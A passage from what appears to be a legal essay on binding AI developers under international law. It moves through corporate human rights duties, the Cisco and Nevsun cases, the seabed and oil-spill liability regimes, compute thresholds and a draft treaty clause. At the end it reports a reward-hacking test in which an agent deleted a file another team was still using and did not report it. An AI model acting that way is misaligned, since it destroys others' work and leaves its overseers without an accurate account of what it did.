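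Companies also already have some access to international organizations, without matching duties. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, cites an estimate that 56 percent of international organizations gave private actors some form of access in 1990, and more than 90 percent did two decades later. Daugirdas mainly argues that states control this access and can withdraw it. By 2012 the Gates Foundation was the WHO's second-largest contributor. Developing countries, worried about the influence of rich outsiders on an organization in which every state is supposed to count, then led a push for rules on how the WHO deals with private actors.

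A treaty that placed duties on AI developers would probably increase this worry, because the companies would expect to take part in the drafting. States could consult them without giving them a vote, and could add the usual clause that the duties do not change anyone's legal status, which would also help answer the claim to immunity.

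## Companies under custom and human rights treaties

Frontier developers are companies, so their closest precedent is the law on companies, which is unsettled. None of the main human rights treaties is addressed to companies. Many scholars and a few judges think that the most basic customary rules, such as the ban on slavery, bind companies anyway, but no international court has held a company liable for breaking one. Lawyers have tried for a quarter of a century to work out what duties companies should have, and their proposals rely on both control and function, usually without separating them.

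### Ratner's four factors

By 2001, Human Rights Watch had accused Shell and Mobil of cooperating with Nigeria's government in suppressing its opponents, and Enron of complicity in abuses in India. In *Corporations and Human Rights*, Ratner (2001) wanted an objective standard for judging such varied claims. For example, is a company responsible because it invests in a repressive country, or only if it does something like give the police the names of suspected troublemakers?

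Ratner's answer is that international law can and should place duties directly on companies, and that the extent of those duties depends on four factors:

- **Ties with the government.** A company may act as the government's agent or be complicit in what the government does. Ratner reads the rules on state responsibility in reverse here. If a state answers for a company that acts on its behalf, the company should have to respect the rights the state must respect.
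- **Connection to the affected people.** Ratner pictures a series of circles around the company, with employees at the center, then their families, then local residents, and finally the whole country. The company owes more to those near the center.
- **The right at stake.** A mining company can use forced labor, but it cannot normally hold an unfair criminal trial. A company's legitimate interests also count, so an employer might have good reason to restrict what staff say at work.
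- **The company's structure.** This settles when the acts of subsidiaries, contractors and employees count as the company's own.

The theory mixes control and function, even within its first factor. A company that runs a prison for the government has public duties because of its function, while one that directs soldiers guarding its pipeline has them because of its control over them. The second factor resembles the argument for binding rebels who control a population. The fourth concerns control over another's conduct, here a parent company's control over its subsidiaries.

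Combining several factors lets each one cover cases that the others miss. A clothing company may have no ties with the government but a great deal of power over the women who sew in its factory. However, Ratner does not give the factors fixed weights, which is a problem when they conflict. Suppose a country's security ministry uses an AI model to search intercepted messages for members of a banned religion, whom the police then arrest and torture. If the developer adapted the model for this purpose, it has close ties with the government, which suggests that it has a duty. But its connection to the believers is weak, which suggests that it does not, since they are neither its staff nor its customers and may never have heard of it. Government ties seem the better guide here, because the developer helped choose the victims.

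Ratner's examples of states accepting corporate duties include the trials of German industrialists after the Second World War, labor and environmental treaties, anti-corruption law and UN sanctions. The evidence is mixed. In the trial of IG Farben's managers, the judges wrote that the company had committed offenses against property, but only the managers were on trial. Bribery treaties require states to punish companies that pay bribes, so under the distinction Vázquez draws for airline treaties, the companies have only indirect obligations. The examples do answer one objection Ratner set out to address, that the nature of international law rules out corporate duties.

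Ratner also says that businesses must be directly involved in working out the details, which need not mean giving them a vote.

### The 2003 Norms

UN experts soon tried to turn ideas like these into a code. On 13 August 2003, a UN sub-commission on human rights approved the result, the *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (Weissbrodt and Kruger 2003). The sub-commission's independent experts advised the states on the UN's Commission on Human Rights.

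The Norms had twenty-three articles in treaty-like language, covering the laws of war, labor, consumer protection and the environment. States kept the primary duty to protect human rights, but companies had corresponding legal duties within their "spheres of activity and influence" to respect, promote and protect those rights and help secure their fulfillment. National and international agencies would monitor the companies, and victims would receive remedies.

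Business groups objected strongly. Thomas Niles, who headed the US Council for International Business, complained in a letter to the *Financial Times* that the Norms would make companies responsible for treaties that governments had negotiated. He thought this would create conflicting legal requirements and distract from efforts to improve national enforcement. In 2004 the Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had "no legal standing". It then asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint someone to study the question again, and in 2005 Kofi Annan chose John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard.

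Ruggie harshly criticized the Norms in his 2006 interim report. He found that they did not simply restate existing law, as their supporters claimed, but applied many provisions of treaties written for states to companies by mere assertion. He wrote that this assertion had "little authoritative basis in international law". He also thought the Norms divided responsibilities badly between states and companies. Because influence was the only principle separating their duties, a company's duties might in practice expand wherever the state was weak or unwilling to act.

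In a further report in 2008, Ruggie dealt with the phrase "sphere of influence", which the UN had already used in its voluntary Global Compact with business. He argued that it combines two different things:

1. **Impact** is the harm that a company's activities or relationships cause.
2. **Leverage** is the company's ability to change what other people do.

Ruggie accepted that a company's impact can make it responsible, but he thought its leverage alone could not, because that would assume that "can implies ought". A large oil company that could persuade a government to build schools does not necessarily violate anyone's right to education by not trying. Governments could exploit a rule based on leverage by neglecting their own duties and waiting for public pressure to make a company perform them. Ruggie also thought physical closeness was an unreliable guide, since an internet company can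 harm users on the other side of the world.

The last point is also a problem for Ratner's circles, at least for AI, because a model's developer can easily do its worst harm to strangers in another country.

### The responsibility to respect

Ruggie's solution was the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. According to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, the Human Rights Council endorsed them in resolution 17/4 in June 2011. The principles have three parts. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy.

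Ruggie chose the word "responsibility" deliberately. Under the principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities, and try to prevent harm directly linked to its products or services through its business relationships. It should do this through due diligence, which means finding out what harm it might do, acting on what it finds and telling people about it. But the introduction says that nothing in the text should be read as "creating new international law obligations". A company's legal liability for harm remains mostly a question for national law.

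This made agreement possible, and the Council endorsed the principles without a vote. Companies could accept a standard of conduct without conceding that they were subjects of international law, and governments kept control over enforcement. However, a company that ignores the principles breaks no international rule, so the victims have no international claim against it. *The Ruggie Rules* lists the direct application of human rights law to companies among the contested questions that Ruggie's work sheds light on. The principles let companies and governments cooperate without settling that question.

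They also treat leverage more carefully than the Norms did. The first step is to determine whether the company caused the harm, contributed to it or is merely linked to it. Leverage matters only after that, to help decide what the company should do. A company that can change a customer's behavior should try, and one that cannot should look for ways to gain leverage or consider ending the relationship.

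### The treaty talks and the October 2026 session

Many governments and campaigners thought voluntary standards were not enough. In June 2014 the Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to set up a working group to negotiate a binding instrument that would "regulate, in international human rights law, the activities" of transnational corporations and other businesses. The leading AI developers are based in China, which voted in favor, and the United States, which voted against.

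The working group's drafts differ from the Norms on the main question here because they address states, although the group shares the Norms' ambition and *Historical Foundations of the UNGP Project* (2024) sees it as a revival of the approach behind them. The 2023 draft, for example, would require each state party to adopt a system of legal liability for human rights abuses by companies. A company would then answer under that state's law, as it does under the Council of Europe's AI convention. Campaigners who want a stronger text mostly accept this design. CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development agencies, lists corporate accountability "under State regulation" along entire value chains among the issues that still need attention.

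The negotiators have moved slowly. At the eleventh session, in October 2025, they went through Articles 12 to 24 and discussed the chair's thirteen proposed reformulations of Articles 4 to 11, according to ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights*. More than 70 states took part. Thirty-five states attended a consultation on the preamble and definitions in May 2026, and Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* reports that their comments showed continuing divisions. An old dispute over whether the treaty should cover all companies or only transnational ones has eased, according to Global Policy Forum's *From the Limbu v Dyson case to global rule-making*, partly because a new proposal put less weight on how a company is organized. Global Policy Forum also complains that most provisions refer back to domestic legal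 systems, which it thinks could preserve existing loopholes.

The scope question would probably make little difference to AI developers, since most frontier developers sell across borders. The references to domestic law matter much more, because they could make a developer's duties vary between countries as much as they do under the Council of Europe's convention.

The twelfth session ran from 12 to 16 October 2026, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *UN binding treaty*. Its main task was procedural. In June, CIDSE wrote in *UN Legally Binding Instrument* (2026) that it expected the session to settle a timetable for 2027 and confirm that a new draft would appear that year. CIDSE wanted "substance over speed". On the opening day, Südwind urged the Austrian government to end its silence and help shape the text, in *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026).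 Ríos (2026), in *Voces latinoamericanas reclaman tratado internacional contra abusos de las transnacionales*, describes representatives of affected communities who traveled from Chile, Brazil and Argentina to ask for a treaty that holds companies to account.

Technology companies came up mainly as targets of campaigners. Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears* quotes the campaigner Letícia Paranhos, who accused Palantir, Chevron, Total and the Israeli water company Mekorot of sharing "a modus operandi of human rights violations and environmental destruction". The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Beyond self-regulation* was an event on whether a binding treaty could deliver accountability in the tech sector. Campaigners seem to want the treaty to cover technology, but an accusation against Palantir does not amount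 to a rule about AI models, which would have to specify what a software supplier must check before a sale and what it must do when a customer misuses the product.

An international tribunal could change the treaty more. Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, reports that the idea of a tribunal to rule on the responsibility of transnational companies had entered the negotiations and was gaining ground in Geneva. Since Vázquez treats international enforcement as a sign of direct duties, a tribunal would bring the treaty much closer to them even if every other article still began with "States Parties shall". The effect would depend on which law the judges applied. If they enforced only national liability rules, companies' international duties would remain indirect. States that have resisted direct duties will probably notice that a tribunal could lead to them, which makes it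 one of the harder proposals to get adopted.

### Forced labor at an Eritrean mine

While diplomats negotiated, victims argued in national courts that customary law already binds companies. Their best result came in Canada. Three Eritrean refugees said that Eritrea's compulsory national service had forced them to help build the Bisha gold mine in harsh and dangerous conditions. Nevsun Resources, a British Columbia company, owned 60 percent of the mine, and the Eritrean state's mining company owned the rest. The refugees sued Nevsun in British Columbia for breaching the customary prohibitions on slavery, forced labor, cruel treatment and crimes against humanity.

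Nevsun asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial, which required it to show that the claims plainly had no chance. In February 2020, in *Nevsun Resources Ltd. v. Araya*, the Supreme Court of Canada refused by five votes to four to dismiss the customary law claims. Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for the majority that custom is automatically part of Canadian law and that some of its rules govern private conduct as well as relations between states. It was therefore not "plain and obvious" that companies enjoy a blanket exclusion from liability for violating those rules.

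Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe replied that the absence of a rule excluding companies does not make them liable, and that the workers needed a customary rule that does. They pointed out that the majority had cited no case from anywhere in which a court had held a company civilly liable for breaching custom.

The dissent has the stronger point about how custom forms. A duty does not come to bind a new class of actors just because nobody has exempted them, and Matos's presumption leads to the same conclusion. But the majority only had to decide whether the claim deserved a trial, and the law was uncertain enough to justify one. The majority could also argue that the prohibition of slavery already binds individuals, so it would be strange if a group of them could avoid it by forming a company. The US judge Pierre Leval made this argument in 2010, when a majority of his court held in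 *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* that customary law does not make companies liable. He objected that businesses would be free to exploit slaves as long as they incorporated.

The Canadian claim never went to trial because Nevsun settled later in 2020 on undisclosed terms. The judgment shows that a senior court thought direct corporate liability arguable, but the court did not find that Nevsun, or any company, had breached custom.

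Even a complete victory for the workers would have done little to regulate frontier AI. The prohibitions in the case apply to everybody, whatever they control and whatever their function, and they do not become stricter as a developer's model becomes more capable. They would cover a developer that used forced labor to prepare its training data, and perhaps one that knowingly helped a government persecute people. But customary law does not prohibit releasing a model without testing it.

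### Cisco and the Alien Tort Statute

For decades, most such claims against companies went to American courts. The Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law, lets federal courts hear a foreigner's civil claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". It was almost unused until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a suit against a foreigner for torture. The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that the statute itself creates no right to sue. But it said judges could create one in a few cases, if the international rule was definite and widely accepted and creating the right would be prudent.

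In the latest case, the plaintiffs accused Cisco Systems, an American maker of networking equipment, and two executives of aiding and abetting abuses against members of the Falun Gong religious movement in China. According to the complaint, Chinese authorities wanted to track believers online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise. Cisco won contracts for a system to do this, called the Golden Shield, and its engineers in California kept supporting and upgrading it. The plaintiffs said the system identified individual believers from their internet use and that officials used its data while torturing them. The trial court dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023.

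In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*, decided on 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, gave two main reasons: creating rights to sue is Congress's job, and these cases always risk interfering with foreign policy because judges have to examine what foreign governments did. The majority left in place the Court's earlier assumption that people can sue over three wrongs known in the eighteenth century: piracy, offenses against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which creates a right to sue torturers, does not cover people who only help them.

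None of this decides whether customary law binds companies. The question in *Cisco* was who may authorize a claim in American courts, and the answer depended on the US Constitution. The same ruling bars new claims against individuals under the statute, yet international law still prohibits individuals from committing crimes against humanity. A direct obligation can exist without a court to enforce it, so closing one country's courts does not remove it.

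Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that, "as all agree", Cisco would have violated universally recognized norms if the allegations were true. That phrase is limited evidence of the majority's view, because the majority did not examine whether those norms bind a company and had no reason to once it had decided that nobody could sue. The Supreme Court had avoided the question before. In 2013 it decided *Kiobel* on the ground that the abuses had happened abroad, and in 2018 it refused to let plaintiffs sue foreign companies under the statute, mainly because of the diplomatic consequences.

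The practical loss is still large. The majority itself noted that many plaintiffs had obtained settlements, some worth millions of dollars, although few had won final judgments. Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues (2026), in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, advise companies that some risk remains, since victims can use a federal law on human trafficking and forced labor, state tort law or foreign law. Congress could also create a new right to sue. Most of these routes would apply domestic law, so they would do little to clarify a company's international duties. Ratner warned in 2001 against relying too heavily on the American cases, partly because most multinational companies had their headquarters elsewhere. Most of the leading AI developers outside China are based in the United States, so the loss of this forum affects their victims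 more than those of most other multinationals.

### Influence over what a model's users do

The complaint against Cisco alleged that the company built a system for a particular customer and knew the system's purpose. A frontier developer usually sells the same model to everybody. Suppose the ministry that searches messages for members of a banned religion uses an ordinary commercial model and never tells the developer what it is doing. What would a duty to protect human rights within the developer's sphere of influence require?

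If the ministry uses a hosted model, the developer has leverage and also some impact, since the model finds believers whom the police would otherwise miss. But several courses of action are open to it, and the word "influence" does not help it choose:

- It could wait for a complaint, or read its customers' requests to look for persecution, which would expose innocent customers to surveillance.
- It could close one account, refuse all security ministries in that country, or withdraw from the country, where hospitals may be using the same model.
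- It could tell other governments what it had found, or threaten to leave unless the ministry released its prisoners.

The 2003 Norms could support nearly all of these steps, because they required companies to promote and protect rights as well as respect them. They would also support stopping at the first step if the company judged that its influence went no further. Neither a manager trying to comply nor a court would know when the company had done enough.

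For the open-weight developer, the two meanings of influence lead to opposite results. Once the ministry has downloaded the model, the developer has no leverage over the ministry. If influence means leverage, the ministry is therefore outside the developer's sphere, and the developer owes the believers nothing. If influence means impact, the sphere includes everyone whom any user of the model might harm. The developer could hardly identify these people, let alone protect them. The developer's share of the harm is also uncertain, because the ministry might have done the same work with a rival's model.

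Basing duties on leverage also creates a bad incentive. If a company's duties grow with its ability to intervene, a developer that hosts its own model takes on more duties by building better monitoring, and it can escape them by publishing the model's weights. Rules meant to make powerful companies more careful would then reward them for giving up control.

The Guiding Principles avoid part of this problem because they apply even to a company that lacks leverage. The ministry's use is arguably linked to the product of either developer. Under the principles, the hosted developer should use its leverage and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship. The open-weight developer cannot do either, but its due diligence should start as early as possible in a new activity, which here means before publication. The developer must still decide what to test for and what result should stop the release,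 and the principles are not binding.

A binding duty would have to be more specific. States could require a developer that hosts its model to suspend a government account within a fixed number of days after learning that the government was using it to select people for arrest because of their religion. They could also require any developer to test a model for listed abilities before publishing its weights, and forbid publication if the model failed. Both rules would still reflect how much control the company has, but the company could tell whether it had complied without measuring its own influence. In a few dangerous industries, states have gone further and written treaties that name the operator who must pay when something goes wrong.

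## Treaty duties attached to a dangerous activity

When a tanker spills oil, its owner has to pay for the damage under a 1969 treaty. The victims need to show that the oil came from the owner's ship, but not that the owner controlled the crew or that carrying oil is a government function.

A treaty can attach duties to a dangerous activity and bind whoever carries it out. This approach is the main alternative to the control and function tests, and it fits Matos's view that states can bind any private party they choose to address. Training a very large AI model is an activity that governments can already roughly measure, so states could borrow from the older regimes for deep-seabed mining and oil spills.

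### Mining the deep seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, called the Area, the common heritage of mankind. Article 137, which the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area* reprints, bars states from claiming sovereignty there and adds, "nor shall any State or natural or juridical person appropriate any part thereof". Juridical persons include companies, so this is one of the few treaty prohibitions that mention companies alongside states.

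A company that wants to mine the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which manages it. The company also needs sponsorship from its state of nationality and from any other state that effectively controls it or whose nationals do. Control is used only to identify the sponsoring states. The company's own duties come from what it does on the seabed.

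Annex III to the Convention, in the Centre for International Law's *1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2019), sets out those duties and the penalties. The Authority can fine a contractor in proportion to its violation. It can suspend or end the contract if the contractor ignores warnings and commits serious, persistent and willful violations, though the contractor normally gets a chance to go to court first. Article 22 of the annex makes the contractor responsible for the actual damage its wrongful acts cause.

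Contractors can also be parties to cases in the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, according to the Tribunal's guide *Jurisdiction*. Commercial arbitrators handle disputes about what a contract means, but they must refer questions about the seabed part of the Convention to the Chamber. Final decisions are enforceable in every state party.

This seems to meet all three of Karavias's conditions for a direct obligation. The Authority's rules apply to the company's own conduct, the company is responsible for a breach, and the Chamber applies international law. But ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Chamber, describes the Convention as a treaty that "binds only States Parties thereto". It explains that sponsorship exists to make companies, which are subjects of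 domestic law, comply with the Convention. Yet it also gives "responsibility" in Article 22 the meaning it has in the law of state responsibility, which suggests that a contractor can commit an international wrong.

The two passages are compatible if the company is bound by its contract and not by the Convention alone. Matos treats seabed contracts as an exception because states chose to make the contractor's consent a condition of its duties. The company consents in return for the exclusive right to mine its site, which only the Authority can grant. Nobody has a similar right to offer AI developers. They train their models in data centers on some state's territory, under its law, and need no international permission.

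The regime is weakest against a company that mines without a contract. Article 137 mentions such companies, but the only consequence it provides is that nobody may recognize their claims. The United States never joined the Convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in the Area under a 1980 US law. A subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one within days. Such a permit would give a company its home government's approval for mining that the Convention allows only under a contract with the Authority.

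Defining the activity was also hard. In the 2011 opinion, the judges counted lifting minerals to the surface and removing the water from them as part of the activity, but not processing on land or shipping to port. They noted that leaving out water removal and waste disposal would have exempted some of the most hazardous things contractors do. A treaty on AI training would face a similar problem, because companies keep training a model after the first long run.

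### Oil spills

The 1969 convention on oil pollution, as amended in 1992, uses a simpler method. Under Article III, which Bashariyat's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)* reprints, the owner "shall be liable for any pollution damage caused by the ship". This liability is strict, so the owner pays even if nobody was careless. The few exceptions include war, extraordinary natural events and damage that a third party caused entirely and on purpose.

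The convention makes the tanker's owner liable even if another company chartered the ship, hired the crew and chose the route. It bars pollution claims against the crew and the charterer unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. Under a control test, victims would have to search charter contracts to find out who was in charge, whereas the owner's name is on a public register.

In return, the owner's liability has a limit, which depends on the size of the ship. AMT Insurance's *Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* gives the current figures in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth somewhat more than a US dollar. The limit is 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus 631 SDR for each further ton up to 140,000. For a ship of 100,000 gross tons:

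- the tonnage above 5,000 is 95,000;
- 95,000 × 631 = 59,945,000 SDR;
- adding the basic 4,510,000 gives a limit of 64,455,000 SDR.

An owner who caused the spill intentionally or recklessly cannot rely on the limit. If the damage exceeds the limit, victims can turn to an international fund, which oil importers pay for. According to the IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), the fund brings total compensation to at most 203 million SDR per incident, including what the owner pays. For this ship, the fund could add up to about 138.5 million SDR. The law firm Thommessen's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* states that the owner of any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance.

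The rule that "the owner … shall be liable" probably does not impose a direct duty, although it sounds as if it does. In the preamble to the convention, in the University of Oslo's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)* (1969), the parties say they wanted "uniform international rules and procedures" on liability. Victims bring their claims in the national courts of the states where the damage occurred, and each party must give its courts the power to hear them. This arrangement is very close to the Warsaw Convention on air travel, which Vázquez reads as obliging states to have their courts apply its liability rules.

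In some countries, judges apply treaties without an implementing statute, so the owner's duty to pay rests on the convention's own text. But judges there do so because the country's constitution allows it, and an owner who refuses to pay has not clearly committed an international wrong.

Whether a shipping company has duties under international law makes little difference to victims. The treaty parties left that question unsettled, but they agreed on who pays, how much and with what insurance, and they must generally enforce one another's judgments.

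### Thresholds in AI laws

Domestic AI laws already pick out developers by what they do, although each does it a little differently.

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as how many businesses use it.

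California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same two thresholds. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois has passed a similar law, which will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

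A revenue threshold spares small firms that cannot afford a compliance department, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is. Models trained with more computation do at least tend to be more capable. Companies can measure this computation, and outsiders can often estimate it.

Suppose a company uses 3×10^25 operations for a training run. That is three times the European threshold, so the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk. It is less than a third of the threshold in California and New York, so this run would not make the company a frontier developer in either state.

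The thresholds suggested in proposals for international agreements vary even more, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). One proposed treaty would ban training above 2.5×10^25 operations, which would make this run illegal.

### A sample treaty duty

A duty that combines elements of the two older regimes might read:

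> Any person that trains an AI model with more than 10^25 operations, counting the training of any earlier model on which it builds, shall notify the Secretariat before passing that figure. The person shall test the model for the abilities listed in the Annex before anyone outside the person's organization can use it, and shall not publish the parameters of a model that has such an ability. While hosting the model, the person shall suspend an account within 72 hours of learning that the account holder is using the model for an attack listed in the Annex. The person shall compensate anyone injured by the person's breach of this article. This article binds that person directly, and the courts of each party shall apply it.

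The Annex would list a few dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur to make a chemical weapon or disable a hospital network.

The run of 3×10^25 operations is above the 10^25 threshold. The counting rule matters if two companies share the work. If one trains a base model with 9×10^24 operations and sells it to another, which trains it further with 2.1×10^25, the total is still 3×10^25, so the second company passes the threshold and has the duties. Without the rule, companies could avoid the duties by passing a model along a chain of firms that each stayed below 10^25.

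A hosted developer can comply with every part of this. If a customer uses the model to attack hospitals, the developer is in breach if it skipped the tests, or if it knew about the attack and left the account open for more than 72 hours, but not merely because the attack happened.

An open-weight developer would have to meet these duties before publishing the parameters, so it could not escape them by publishing. But the paragraph is stricter on open-weight developers, since a developer that hosts its model may offer one with a listed ability if it relies on safeguards and monitoring. Supporters of open models could reasonably object that this favors the largest closed companies.

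Testing is harder than the draft suggests. Scholefield and colleagues describe AI model evaluation as an immature science that cannot certify a model as safe. They also report Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, while one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions may still be no help to someone trying to build a weapon. The ban on publication would therefore stop some harmless models, so the duty to test is easier to defend.

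States could instead copy the oil convention more closely and make the developer pay whether or not it broke a rule. The oil convention excuses the owner when a third party deliberately causes all the damage. If an AI treaty kept that exception, the developer would have a good defense in most cases of misuse. Nuclear law is stricter. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators stay liable for harm that others cause if the operators' security was inadequate. They think AI companies should similarly be liable for misuse. Such liability is reasonable when someone steals an unpublished model. But liability for all later misuse would amount to a ban on publishing for an open-weight developer, because the company could never know how much it might owe.

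A liability limit would also be difficult to set. A ship's tonnage is a fair guide to how much oil it can spill, but the computation behind a model is a much poorer guide to how much damage its users can do.

### Whether the duty should be direct

States could put the same paragraph into a treaty that requires each party to enact it as domestic law. Matos advises states to impose direct duties only where domestic law cannot adequately protect a distinct international interest. They should also consider whether a direct duty conflicts with domestic duties and where anyone could enforce it.

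The Annex has to be short to satisfy the first condition. Dangerous models can harm people in countries that had no say in their release, and nearly every state already wants to prevent chemical attacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states, according to Tech Policy Press. But governments disagree about what a model may say on religion or politics, and Matos warns against a common rule on matters where states can legitimately balance values differently.

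The gap in domestic regulation is real but fairly narrow. Tech Policy Press pointed out in April 2026 that the chemical weapons organization cannot make an AI company submit its tests for review, and that neither EU law nor the American state laws enacted by then specifically covered tests for weapons-related abilities. Some careless developers may still be liable under ordinary negligence law. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the required care, even though many other tugs had none either. A court could similarly decide that a developer should have run a test that its competitors also skipped.

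Conflicts with domestic law are harder to avoid. Suppose a hosted developer learns that a customer is attacking hospitals abroad, and police in its home country ask it to leave the account open for a week so that they can trace the attacker. The treaty requires suspension within 72 hours, so the developer would have to either breach the treaty or refuse the police. The drafters could add an exception for police investigations, but a government that wanted to protect the attacker could abuse it.

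The weakest point of this approach is the lack of a suitable forum for claims. Matos notes that new international courts are expensive and that most existing ones cannot hear claims against private parties. The Seabed Disputes Chamber can hear such claims, but only about seabed mining. American courts have become less promising since *Cisco v. Doe*. Scholefield and colleagues propose an administrative alternative, in which an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

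The best case for a direct duty is that domestic rules can disappear quickly. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A treaty duty would have survived that decision, at least until the United States withdrew, and courts in other countries could have enforced it against developers' assets there. Developers would also have the same duties in every member state, whereas their duties under the Council of Europe's AI convention can vary by state.

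The best case against a direct duty is that the oil convention already provides most of these benefits without one. An AI treaty modeled on it could define who is liable and how to count operations, let victims sue at home, and require every party to enforce the judgments. National regulators would carry out inspections, using staff, search powers and experience that no secretariat would have for years. Matos also observes that domestic law is usually better at resolving conflicts between duties.

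A direct duty would help most when a developer's home state has joined the treaty but has not passed the law needed to implement it, or has stopped enforcing it. If the home state enforces the treaty, a direct duty adds little, and if the state has not joined, a court may be unable to enforce an order against the company. The oil model therefore looks better for a first treaty. States could add direct duties later if some parties failed to implement the treaty.

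### Keeping the threshold current

A fixed threshold becomes outdated whichever kind of treaty states choose. Better training methods reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. If they halve it every year, a model as capable as the one trained with 3×10^25 operations would take only 7.5×10^24 two years later, and its developer would have no duties under the sample paragraph. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more companies with ordinary models over the threshold.

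Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for states to review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year, and an argument for revising it every couple of months. Treaty figures usually change more slowly. Under the oil convention, for example, the International Maritime Organization's Legal Committee agreed in October 2000 to raise the liability limits by 50.37 percent, and the increase took effect in November 2003. AI developers would go through several generations of models in that time.

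States could let a technical committee change the threshold without a new treaty. A government might hesitate to accept this, because the committee could extend the duty to the country's companies without the government's consent. It would be easier to accept if each state could object within a set period, but then the threshold might differ from country to country.

States could also combine measures, as the EU does, by using a computation threshold as a first filter and letting regulators designate capable models that fall below it. That would cover some of the efficient newcomers. But a company could no longer tell for certain from its own records whether the treaty covered it, and avoiding that uncertainty was a main reason for naming an activity.

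### Home states that stay out

A treaty that neither the United States nor China joined would not cover most of the activity it was meant to regulate. Matos warns that states may also shield companies from the effects of a judgment. A home state might forbid a developer from handing over documents, refuse to enforce foreign orders, or retaliate against countries whose courts seized the company's property.

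The oil convention partly addresses this problem by obliging each party to make sure that tankers entering its ports carry the required insurance, wherever they are registered. An owner whose home state never joined still needs insurance to deliver oil to a member state.

A hosted service could face a similar rule. Parties could refuse to let a developer sell access in their countries until it showed that it had notified the secretariat and run the tests. The developer might comply to keep its customers there. This would work only if the parties were a large enough market and their hospitals and ministries were willing to do without the model if the developer refused.

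The port rule does not work for an open-weight developer in a country outside the treaty. The developer may have no customers to lose in the member states, and people there could still download the model. Parties could forbid their cloud companies to run the model, but an attacker with suitable hardware of their own could run it anyway.

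## Autonomous agents as bearers of duties

An attacker in a country outside every AI treaty can download an open-weight model and run it as an agent on private hardware. Rules for developers and cloud companies would not cover an attack carried out this way, so it would be convenient if international law could bind the agent itself.

No treaty or customary rule imposes duties on autonomous agents today. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions binds rebels without their consent and without any prior legal personality, so an agent's lack of both does not rule out such duties. The harder question is whether a duty addressed to an agent could have any effect.

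### What an addressee needs

An entity can usefully bear a duty only if it meets four conditions. No treaty lists them, but they follow from what a direct obligation is:

1. It stays identifiable over time, so that a court can tell whether the entity facing a claim is the one that broke the rule.
2. It can receive the rule in a form that could change what it does.
3. It can follow the rule, which is the ability to comply that the Yugoslavia tribunal looked for in armed groups.
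4. It can answer for a breach, for example by paying reparation. Otherwise the duty fails Karavias's condition that the entity itself be responsible.

A company easily meets all four conditions because it has a name on a public register, an office that receives mail, managers who can change its conduct, and a bank account. The Albanian rebels in Macedonia met at least the first three, since they had a recognized leader who could agree to disarm and a force that kept the agreement.

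Current agents are best at receiving the rule. A model can read a treaty within seconds and answer questions about it. This does not ensure that it will comply, and researchers have started to measure whether models do.

### How often agents break rules

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system instead of doing the job. Each of 20 models attempts 25 ordinary work scenarios, and its score is the share of runs in which it cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

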